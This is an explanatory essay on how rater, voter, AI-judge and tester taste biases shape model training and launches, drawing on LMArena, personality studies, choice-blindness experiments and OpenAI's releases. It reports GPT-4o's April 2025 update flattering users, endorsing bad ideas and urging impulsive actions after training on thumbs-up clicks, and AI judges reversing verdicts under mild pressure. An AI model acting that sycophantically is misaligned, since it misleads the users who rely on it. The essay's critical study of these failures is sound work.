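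The survey measured values, so it doesn't show whether people differ as much over tone or layout. But raters can only choose among the answers they see, which is a problem for taste as well as values. When the models wrote four answers to a prompt independently, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average and one that stressed security 30% of the time. Telling a model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values raised these shares to 60% and 53%.

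The difference also affected training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used an AI judge to choose the answers that best fitted a given value, then trained models on those choices. With independently written answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original at expressing that value only about half the time, no better than chance. With the deliberately varied answers, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. By analogy, if a model writes four cheerful answers with headings, even a perfectly representative panel cannot choose a plain one.

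### Users who vote

Voting sites collect judgements from volunteers. On LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them or declare a tie. The site then ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's raters had to infer what a stranger wanted from the prompt. But the voters are self-selected, and people who compare chatbots in their spare time may have different tastes from people who just want an email written.

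Voters may also favour a model for its formatting. LMArena introduced an adjustment for this, style control, in 2024. Its original version measures the length of each answer and counts the headings, bold passages and list items, then estimates from all the votes how much each of these helps an answer win. With a single style feature, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w·(f_A − f_B))

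where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, f_A and f_B are the amounts of styling in their answers, and w is the weight that voters give to styling. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41, and its heavier formatting accounts for 0.20 of that. The gap in strength is then 0.21, and A would be expected to win only about 55% of the votes if both models formatted their answers alike.

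This correction covers only features that someone has thought to count, so a model can still gain from flattery or jokes. It can also overcorrect. If voters choose longer answers because they contain more useful advice, w includes some of that usefulness, and the adjustment removes credit for it from the models that gave the advice.

The issue became public in April 2025, when Meta announced Llama 4 with a ranking near the top of LMArena. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The experimental model wrote long, chatty answers with many emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it published a sample of the votes with the answers so people could judge for themselves. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena added it. Some of the drop may reflect differences other than style, which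 others couldn't check because Meta didn't release the experimental version.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They analysed records of 2 million votes on 243 models and found that LMArena had let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

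When a developer picks the version with the highest of 27 scores, that score is partly luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen version would correct this. But if the versions also differ in manner, the developer has picked the manner that voters like best, and new votes will show the same preference. This selection fits the model to the voters' taste even if the developer never trains on their votes.

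Developers can also train on LMArena's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 30% combined. When they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The win rate doesn't show whether the model became better at the tasks people bring to the site or better at pleasing them.

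Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and they disclose that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few votes. LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that every developer was welcome to submit more models for testing. It denied that a developer who submits many versions puts others at an unfair disadvantage. Even if LMArena is right about fairness between companies, private testing lets a developer find out which of its versions voters like best before it releases one.

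### Which personality do users like?

*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) describes a controlled experiment on how a chatbot's personality affects people's opinion of it. The researchers recruited 150 American adults online and gave them up to ten minutes to plan a day trip to New York with a chatbot. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, with prompts that set the five traits psychologists commonly measure (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) all to low, all to medium or all to high. Fifty people used each version and then rated its intelligence, likeability and human-likeness, how much they enjoyed and trusted it, and whether they intended to use it.

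The medium personality scored higher than the low one on all six measures, which is unsurprising because a chatbot with every trait set to low is meant to be disagreeable, careless and anxious. The comparison with the high personality is better evidence of how much character people want, and in that comparison the medium one was reliably ahead only on intelligence and likeability. Rahman and Desai describe an inverted U, with approval highest in the middle, but their data show it clearly only for those two measures.

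The intelligence ratings are the most relevant to taste. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the medium chatbot 4.31 on average and the high one 3.82, though both used the same underlying model. People didn't get more done with the medium chatbot. Forty-one of its 50 users finished all the planning steps, compared with 45 for the high version and 44 for the low one, differences small enough to be due to chance. However, the prompts changed traits such as diligence as well as wording, so the medium chatbot may have given better advice. The six measures record only what people thought of the chatbot, so they don't show whether the itineraries were better.

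Rahman and Desai also report that people preferred a chatbot whose personality resembled their own. They gave each participant a personality test and calculated

similarity = 1 − d/√80

where d is the distance between the person's five scores and the chatbot's settings, and √80 is the largest distance possible. Higher similarity went with higher ratings on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30.

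Much of this association may come from how the scale works. Each trait runs from 1 to 5 and the medium chatbot sits at 3, so nobody can differ from it by more than 2 on any trait. Similarity to the medium chatbot therefore can't fall below 0.5, while similarity to the low and high chatbots can fall to 0. The typical similarity was 0.72 for the medium version, 0.54 for the high and 0.30 for the low. People who resembled their chatbot had mostly been given the medium one, which was also the most popular.

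When the researchers accounted for which chatbot each person had used, the link largely disappeared. Similarity still improved the prediction only for trust, and that result barely reached significance (p = 0.049, against the conventional cutoff of 0.05). A larger study might find a real effect. For now, there is better evidence that people dislike a cold and careless chatbot than that they want one like themselves. Participants also spent only ten minutes with their chatbot, and a personality that is pleasant at first may become tiresome after a month.

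### AI judges

AI judges have themselves been tuned, so they already reflect earlier people's preferences. Many developers also train their models to have a particular character. *Side Effects of Character Training*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tested a set of models trained on different constitutions (written descriptions of the values and traits a model should have) and found that most took on the intended character. A developer who uses such a model as a judge needs to know whether its character affects its verdicts.

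In November 2026, Garg tested this in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* by asking language models trained to have different characters to score the same stories. Any differences between the scores therefore had to come from the judges. The judge's character shifted the scores, but judges gave only slightly better scores to stories by models that shared their character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own family.

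This result separates two worries. The first is that a judge favours text by models like itself. That favouritism was small in Garg's experiment, and a developer could address it by choosing a judge from another company. The second is that every judge has a character that affects its scores, whoever wrote the text. Changing the judge would only replace one character with another.

A shift in scores doesn't always change what a model learns. If one judge scores every story a point lower than another does, the difference between the judges cancels when training compares two stories, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between the stories' scores. The judge's character matters when it raises some stories' scores more than others and so changes which story wins. Taste plays a large part in judging stories, so the effect may well be smaller for answers about tax law.

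An AI judge may rate its own answers highly because they are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites* that earlier studies often mistook real differences in quality for bias. Other studies wrongly assumed that AI judges and people spread their ratings over the scale in the same way.

Suppose people give a model's answers 7 out of 10 on average and a rival's answers 6, while the model, acting as judge, gives them 8 and 6. One point of its two-point gap matches the human ratings. The extra point could be bias toward its own answers, or the model may just use more of the scale than people do. To find out, we could have it score answers from two other models that people also rate 7 and 6. If it again puts them two points apart, it probably exaggerates differences in general, and the extra point isn't evidence of bias toward its own answers.

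Developers can also tell a judge model what to prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and told it to pick the answer that better fitted a named value. On 120 comparisons that people had labelled, it matched their labels 86% of the time for secular versus traditional values and 78% of the time for self-expression versus security. A model can therefore apply a stated preference, though with a fair number of mistakes. The model's own leanings can affect the verdict more when the instructions only ask which answer is better.

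### How the three groups compare

A large number of judgements can come from a small number of people. InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 40 people, and most had a single rater. LMArena's millions of votes come from a much larger crowd, although someone who votes every day has more influence than someone who votes once. An AI judge can make a million comparisons that all reflect one taste, blended from the preferences of the people who trained it. If a developer uses only that judge for a whole training run, no other taste offsets it.

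Each group can also notice different things. Hired raters can take time to check facts, and OpenAI told its raters to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise, but they don't see how the person who wrote the prompt uses the answer. Users do, and those who use an assistant every day can also notice repetition, as ChatGPT's users did when they complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A visitor to LMArena who reads two answers and leaves has little chance of spotting a habit like that. An AI judge can apply the same rubric consistently to thousands of long answers because it doesn't get tired or bored, but it also lacks the boredom that alerts people to a repeated joke.

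All three groups probably prefer answers that look thorough. Length and formatting often explain why hired raters disagree, LMArena had to adjust for both, and reward models tend to rely on style more than people do. However, some datasets favour features that others penalise. The taste for agreement that encourages sycophancy may be just as widespread.

The groups aren't independent, either. AI judges are trained on human comparisons, and human raters choose among answers written by a tuned model. Many raters also use chatbots themselves and may have come to expect headings and a friendly opening line. If hired raters, voters and an AI judge all prefer the answer with headings, the judge's preference may come from training on comparisons made by people like those in the other two groups.

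## How do developers' impressions affect which model is released?

Hired raters, voters and AI judges mostly compare single answers. The people who approve a release have to judge a whole model, partly from the impressions of colleagues who have spent time with it. They can give a few testers' impressions more weight than the judgments of thousands of raters, or less weight than those impressions deserve.

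### What testers do in a vibe check

OpenAI runs informal trials of new models, known as vibe checks, to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. The testers consider whether the answers feel helpful, respectful and consistent with the Model Spec. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who have internalised the Spec, but acknowledges that taste also affects their judgement.

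The other checks are more formal. Offline evaluations test the model on fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Some safety evaluations can stop a launch, but in early 2025 these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

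All of these measure something that somebody chose in advance. In a vibe check, a tester can notice a fault that nobody thought to measure, as employees did with GPT-5.5's goblins. But a tester who finds a model grating may just dislike its style, and that can feel much the same as noticing a fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. Each combined many small changes that the company had tested separately. The April 2025 update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

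OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted the signals, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main reward lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.2, and each of three changes raises it by 0.1. With only one change, a flattering answer still scores 0.1 lower, so training at a β of 0.1 cuts flattery from 10% of answers to about 4%, and separate tests of the three changes would each show flattery falling. With all three, a flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and training raises flattery from 10% to 23%.

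*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision to launch from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions, and the company kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

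Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran the vibe check and reported that HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The update had good results, and OpenAI launched it despite this subjective complaint. On 25 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

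Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic to some degree. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

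The good measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The A/B test counted thumbs-up clicks, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, training on those clicks makes the model more flattering, and a test that counts the same clicks shows an improvement. Side-by-side choices and return visits may favour flattery too. The offline evaluations didn't depend on what users liked, but OpenAI says they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Of the company's checks, only the vibe check gave any sign of the problem.

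In its first, shorter statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A brief trial therefore may not prove that users share a taste, because people can like something during the trial and no longer like it a week later.

After OpenAI published a fuller account, Willison (2025) judged that the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. The testers were right to be uneasy, and OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention. But a manager can do little with a report that a model feels slightly off. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. They didn't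 name the more serious problem, that the model endorsed bad ideas.

But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test report, or if different testers noticed different things. Either way, the people deciding on the release needed a specific claim, such as "HH praises business plans that GG would criticise". Someone could have checked that by giving both versions fifty bad plans and counting how many each endorsed.

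OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and to block launches on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to give vibe checks more weight, add sycophancy tests, improve its other evaluations, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

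### GPT-4.5 and the "high-taste" testers

Two months before the GPT-4o update, testers' impressions had favoured another model, GPT-4.5. On 17 February 2025, Altman posted that trying it had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment among "high-taste testers" than he expected, according to BGR's *Sam Altman says GPT-4.5 feels like AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across many fields.

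OpenAI released the model ten days later. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as more natural to talk to, with greater emotional intelligence and a stronger aesthetic sense. In one example, GPT-4.5 responds to a user who has just failed a test with two lines of sympathy and asks whether they want to talk or would prefer a distraction, while the answer shown for comparison is a six-point list of advice. The company also reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to score gaps of 0.27 to 0.54. The preference was moderate, as testers still preferred GPT-4o on about two queries in five.

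Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, tried GPT-4.5 for a few days before launch. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) quotes him as saying that everything was a little better, but not in ways that were easy to point to. Karpathy then posted answers to five humorous prompts from GPT-4.5 and an older model (GPT-4o according to Willison, GPT-4 according to others) and asked the public to vote without knowing which model wrote which. The older model won four of the five rounds. GPT-4.5 received 56% of the votes on the first prompt, 43% on the second and 35% on the third, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025).

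Karpathy himself had preferred GPT-4.5 all five times. TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), a summary of a talk show, reports that he attributed the difference to "high taste", since he could spot a punchier roast or a cleverer rhyme scheme that casual voters missed. Some people who replied agreed, and one wrote that "the voters have poor taste".

This explanation has some merit. People who read a lot of poetry notice things about rhyme and metre that others don't, and a panel of casual readers can reward the more obvious joke. *On GPT-4.5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects reactions from several people who thought the difference was clear. The writer Nabeel Qureshi found the difference stark in the poem, and recalled studies in which people preferred GPT-4's poetry to that of great poets.

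Mowshowitz thought highly of GPT-4.5's taste, but he preferred the older model's answer in three of the five pairs. In those three, he found both answers bad and the older model's slightly less awful. A reader commenting on the copy of *On GPT-4.5* at the forum LessWrong wrote that someone who didn't know the context would mainly notice how similar the answers in each pair were, and that they were bad in basically the same way. If so, people taking the poll may have been asked to find a large difference where there was hardly any.

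Five prompts are also weak evidence of which model is better in general, however many people vote. If GPT-4.5 were the better model on 57% of prompts, it would still win at most one of five rounds about 11% of the time. Karpathy's prompts all called for humour, while OpenAI's testers judged other kinds of query too. The poll therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's figures, but it is evidence against the idea that most people would recognise GPT-4.5's superiority in humour, which was supposed to be one of its strengths.

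A more basic objection, raised by Mowshowitz, is that taste may come to mean whatever people with taste prefer, which is circular. If testers count as high-taste because they prefer GPT-4.5, their approval can't be evidence for GPT-4.5. A developer can test the claim only by choosing testers by some other standard. For example, it could choose people whose earlier blind verdicts had predicted what users preferred after a month, or editors with a record of picking good writing, and then see which model they prefer. Neither Altman's post nor the poll includes such a standard.

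The label also put pressure on people who weren't impressed. One user compared GPT-4.5 to a basket of truffles, a prized ingredient they weren't refined enough to appreciate on its own. Mowshowitz thought this sounded like a response to bullying by people who claimed that anyone who disliked the model had no taste. Testers inside a company may feel the same pressure if their chief executive has already said what people with taste think of the model.

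In another post, Karpathy described an "evaluation crisis" in which he no longer knew which measurements to trust. He had turned to vibe checks instead, but feared they were misleading because of "too much opportunity for confirmation bias, too low sample size". Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes.

### Whose needs does the tester have in mind?

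Two careful testers can disagree because they want different things from the answer. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this by looking at how people try out models and then imitating the practice in an experiment.

They first surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, nearly all of them AI experts or other technical people. Of these, 82% had tried out a model informally with their own prompts or tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. Most of these testers were not relying on taste alone, since 92% said they judged answers by correctness, while 59% named clarity and 41% named fit with the way they work.

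Itzhak and colleagues also gathered 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They included only reports that named the models, described at least one actual test and gave a qualitative judgement. They used language models, chosen by "vibe-testing" according to a footnote, to help extract and label the tests, and they checked the results.

They derived a two-part definition from the two sources. People who vibe-test adapt their inputs (what they ask and how they frame it) and the criteria they use to judge the outputs. Inputs vary in task type, difficulty, the background supplied and how much the prompt leaves open. The criteria include clarity, mental effort, tone and trustworthiness. For example, a beginner and a professional might both ask for a sorting function, but the beginner may mention that they are learning Python and want each line explained, while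 the professional wants code to paste into a project.

The experiment varied the two parts separately. The researchers took 100 short programming problems from each of two standard benchmarks and described four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. For each user, a language model rewrote the problems to suit that person's situation. AI judges then compared two models' answers on seven criteria, weighted by what the user was supposed to care about. If only one answer contained working code, it won regardless of style. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the problems without adding anything about the user.

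The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, on one benchmark.

| Assumed user | Original prompt | Prompt rewritten for the user | Neutral paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 55% | 2% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 43% | 10% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |

In the first column, the prompts are the same for every user and only the criteria change. Changing the criteria alone took GPT-5.1 from losing almost every comparison to winning nine in ten. The researchers inspected the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length like a tutor, and the simulated beginners preferred the longer explanations.

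When the prompt described the beginner's situation (second column), GPT-5.1 won 77% of the comparisons, presumably because the added context led it to explain its answers. Neutral paraphrases had almost no effect, so the change didn't come from rewording alone. The results against GPT-4o were similar, with GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rising from 9% to 94%. The shifts were much smaller between two Qwen models of different sizes.

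No beginners took part. The researchers wrote the four descriptions, and AI judges decided what such people would like. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were among both the judges and the models being compared, and GPT-5.1 also rewrote many of the prompts. Favouritism can't easily explain GPT-5.1's 3%, but it might have contributed to the recovery. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts. Agreement was lower on the eight comparisons with rewritten prompts, a result the researchers call inconclusive. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of the criteria than for that of the rewritten prompts.

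If real users differ in a similar way, experienced model designers may prefer a model that beginners would find abrupt. Voters and "high-taste" testers may also have judged GPT-4.5 by different criteria, without either group being wrong. A tester's verdict is more useful if the tester says which users they had in mind.

### How an impression confirms itself

An informal tester decides what to ask, how to judge the answers, which ones to show colleagues and when to stop. Each choice can make a first impression look like evidence, even if the tester is honest. For example, if two models are equally good, the tester's favourite will still win about half the prompts, and showing colleagues mostly those wins would make it look better.

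The simplest way to go wrong is to choose which examples to show. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts and shows colleagues the five that best illustrate the favourite's strengths. Even if the two models are equally likely to win on each prompt, the favourite has a 99.4% chance of winning at least five. Colleagues who see only those five will think that it won every time.

Choosing when to stop is harder to notice. Suppose the tester continues until the favourite is ahead by three, then stops, convinced. The chance of reaching that lead within 20 prompts is about 50%. If the tester had to finish all 20 and count only the final score, the chance of a lead of at least three would be about 25%. Stopping freely therefore doubles the chance of a false result, and a tester who is disappointed after 20 prompts can still try more.

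Testers can also change their criteria after reading the answers. Suppose a tester's favourite model has a 50% chance of being better on each of three qualities, clarity, tone and depth, and the three are independent. It will be better on at least one of them seven times out of eight, so a tester who chooses the most important quality after reading the answers will usually find a reason to prefer the favourite. People also know their own reasons poorly, so the tester may sincerely believe that depth, for example, was the standard all along.

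Developers' choice of prompts may favour one model over another. A developer who has heard that a model is witty will ask it for jokes, and one who suspects it of flattery will show it bad poems. Both may find what they expected without learning how the model compares with others on the questions most users ask.

### A procedure for blind trials

Informal exploration is still useful because developers can't write a test for a fault nobody has noticed. They can use it to spot possible faults, then test for them on new prompts under stricter rules. The rules below are common in experiments and would cost little compared with training a model.

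Before the trial, each tester writes down what they expect to find and what would change their mind. Predictions should be specific enough to turn out false, such as "The new model will endorse more than half of these unsound business plans, and the old one fewer than a quarter," whereas "The new model feels warmer" is too vague. Testers should also state which users they have in mind and which criteria matter most to those users.

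Before the trial starts, someone other than the testers draws the prompts from the kinds of requests that users make and decides how many to use. Twenty is usually too few. If people prefer one model on 60% of prompts, a trial with 20 prompts will miss that difference about seven times in eight at the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 200 prompts would detect it four times in five. The trial should include some long conversations, because a pet phrase or steady flattery may seem harmless in a single reply.

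To hide which model wrote each answer, the organiser removes the model names and shuffles the order of the answers for every prompt. This may not be enough if a model has a recognisable style. In August 2025, a developer who made a public blind test of GPT-5 against GPT-4o told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which", as quoted by First AI Movers.

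That instruction makes the models harder to identify but removes part of what users will see. A developer can run one round with formatting and one without, and ask testers after each to guess which model wrote which answer. If they guess much better than chance, hiding the names didn't conceal which model was which. It also helps to include some pairs in which both answers come from the same model, because any consistent difference in feel that testers report between those is imagined.

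Each tester records a verdict, the passage that prompted it and the harm it might do before seeing anyone else's notes. Five people who reach the same complaint separately provide much better evidence than five who agree with the first message in a Slack channel. Recording the passage lets others check whether the problem is one of manner or substance. If a tester wrote only "too gushing" next to a reply that endorsed a dangerous plan, a reader could still see the problem the tester had missed.

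The developer sets a rule before the trial for what to do if impressions and measurements disagree. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on qualitative signals is such a rule, but it doesn't specify how strong the signal must be or who decides. The GPT-4o incident doesn't show how often such warnings are right, since it is a single case that became public because the warning was correct.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will give 8 correct warnings and 27 false alarms, so only about 23% of their warnings will be correct. That is too low to justify cancelling every update that feels wrong, but high enough to justify a delay of a few days. A developer could replace these invented numbers with its own by recording testers' warnings and what happened afterwards.

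A sensible rule would pause the launch when two testers independently report the same specific fault, and give someone a fixed time to build a test for it. If the test confirms the fault, the developer fixes the model before releasing it. If it doesn't, a named person decides whether to release the model and writes down why. Testers' praise should count for less than their concerns, since a model that fails a safety evaluation shouldn't be released even if testers love talking to it.

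The new test also needs to check each model against a fixed standard. GG already flattered users too much, so comparing the new model, HH, only with GG would have been a poor test. Counting how often each version broke the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy would have shown that both were too sycophantic.

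## Why is taste bias hard to see?

Blind trials keep testers from favouring a model because of its name, but a tester who likes headings will still prefer answers that have them. Other common checks include asking raters to explain their choices, measuring how often raters agree, hiring more raters, and scoring the finished model on new prompts. All of these can give good results while a shared taste distorts the training.

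### Raters may not know why they preferred an answer

Raters who choose an answer for its bullet points may not give that as their reason. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a 1970s experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to judge four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They explained their choices by differences they thought they saw.

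People can also fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with the option they rejected, which is called choice blindness. In the first experiment on it, people said which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then swapped the photographs by sleight of hand and asked them to explain their choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants called out only 13% of these swaps, though its pupil measurements suggest that some people notice a swap without saying so. In a replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, the rate was 16.9%. After people had caught one swap, they were more likely to catch another if they had felt certain of their choice. Participants also came to like the face they had supposedly chosen slightly more, but only for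 a few minutes.

Wu tried the same trick on people rating AI answers. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH dataset. After half of the choices, participants saw the answer they had chosen and were asked why it was better. On four of the 20 pairs, they saw the other answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one". Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus, the morning star, became associated with the Devil. The participant was then shown a muddled answer that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

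Some of the people behind the 91% of swaps that went unreported did remember something of their choice. In 69 cases, the explanation matched the answer the participant had actually picked. It matched the answer swapped in for it in 42 cases, and in 71 it was too vague to tell, as with "Good response. I like it". Nine people who hadn't reported any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The setting also differed from ordinary rating work, in which people often see both answers throughout and rarely have to write a justification.

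The experiment shows how readily some people explain a choice they never made, though failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that someone had no good reason for the original choice. The stocking study is a closer parallel to the bullet points, because position affected the choice and nobody knew it. If a developer asks raters why they prefer the bulleted answer, the raters may say that it is clearer and sincerely believe this.

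AI judges don't solve the problem. Wu asked fifteen language models to choose between answers and explain their choices, then falsely told them that they had preferred the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected the false report, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models' earlier explanations were still in the conversation, which made the error easier to spot. When Wu had them state a choice without explaining it, four models accepted the false report significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still corrected the report almost every time.

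Mild pressure had a larger effect. Wu correctly reminded the models of their choice, but added that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may change their answers less often. But a judge that switches this easily, then justifies its new verdict, provides little evidence about what drove its original choice.

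### How many bad labels can a reward model absorb?

Wu next tested whether developers would notice if many recorded choices were wrong, by reversing a random share of the labels in the HH dataset and training reward models on the result. Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% reversed, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

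The average gap between the two scores, called the margin, shrank much sooner. It halved when Wu reversed 16.3% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and 32.6% for one with 2 billion. Wu's abstract describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged" at these levels. That description fits a drop of one or two points, but a careful developer could notice a drop of 4.5 points.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, wrong labels can shrink the margin between two answers' scores before they affect pairwise accuracy. Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A, and a random fifth of the labels are wrong. The recorded share is then 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%, or 65%. The margin falls from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still has the higher score, so pairwise accuracy doesn't change.

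To find out whether the damaged reward models were still useful, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then used each reward model to pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks. With no labels reversed, choosing from 64 answers raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels and disappeared at 50%, where the labels carry no information. But every damaged reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress.

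When Wu reversed the labels on only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models lost nearly all of their signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Taste is also most likely to decide the choice in pairs that are close in quality. The correlation between the models' scores and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

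Taste bias is harder to catch than random labeling errors. A reward model trained on labels with random errors does slightly worse on new labels, which gives the developer a faint warning. A model that has learned its raters' taste shows no such drop if the new labels come from raters with the same taste, so the developer gets no warning.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

Some raters may have had no preference before they had to give one on the form. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research on constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. They may also choose one option over another but rate the rejected option higher when they score the two separately.

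The researchers attributed 14 of the 44 inconsistent cases mentioned earlier to constructed preferences. One rater scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other. In a second dataset, raters scored how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. For requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points, although this figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

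Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a constructed preference can still be worth training on. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and a developer can defend using it. They object to treating responses from people with no preference in the same way, or responses that vary with something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers.

A rater who picks the bulleted version of three recipes out of four, whatever the order, has a stable taste that may be worth serving, while one who picks it only when it appears on the left prefers the left position. A single comparison can't distinguish these raters, and most preference datasets contain only one judgement per rater on each pair.

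Inconsistent ratings don't always average out over a large dataset. They didn't in the harm ratings, because the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The study doesn't show that a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better. Consistency alone doesn't prove good judgement, because a rater can consistently dislike exclamation marks.

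### Agreement can't reveal a taste that everyone shares

Shared taste can make ratings look more reliable, because developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality. Suppose two answers are equally good, and only one has bullet points. Two raters who don't care about bullet points will choose at random and agree half the time. If each has an 80% chance of picking the answer with bullet points, they will agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time.

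More elaborate statistics can't solve this either. If every rater adds the same w·f to an answer's quality q, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ((q_A + w·f_A) − (q_B + w·f_B))

Now suppose instead that the raters have no taste at all, and that the true quality of an answer is Q = q + w·f. The formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Q_A − Q_B)

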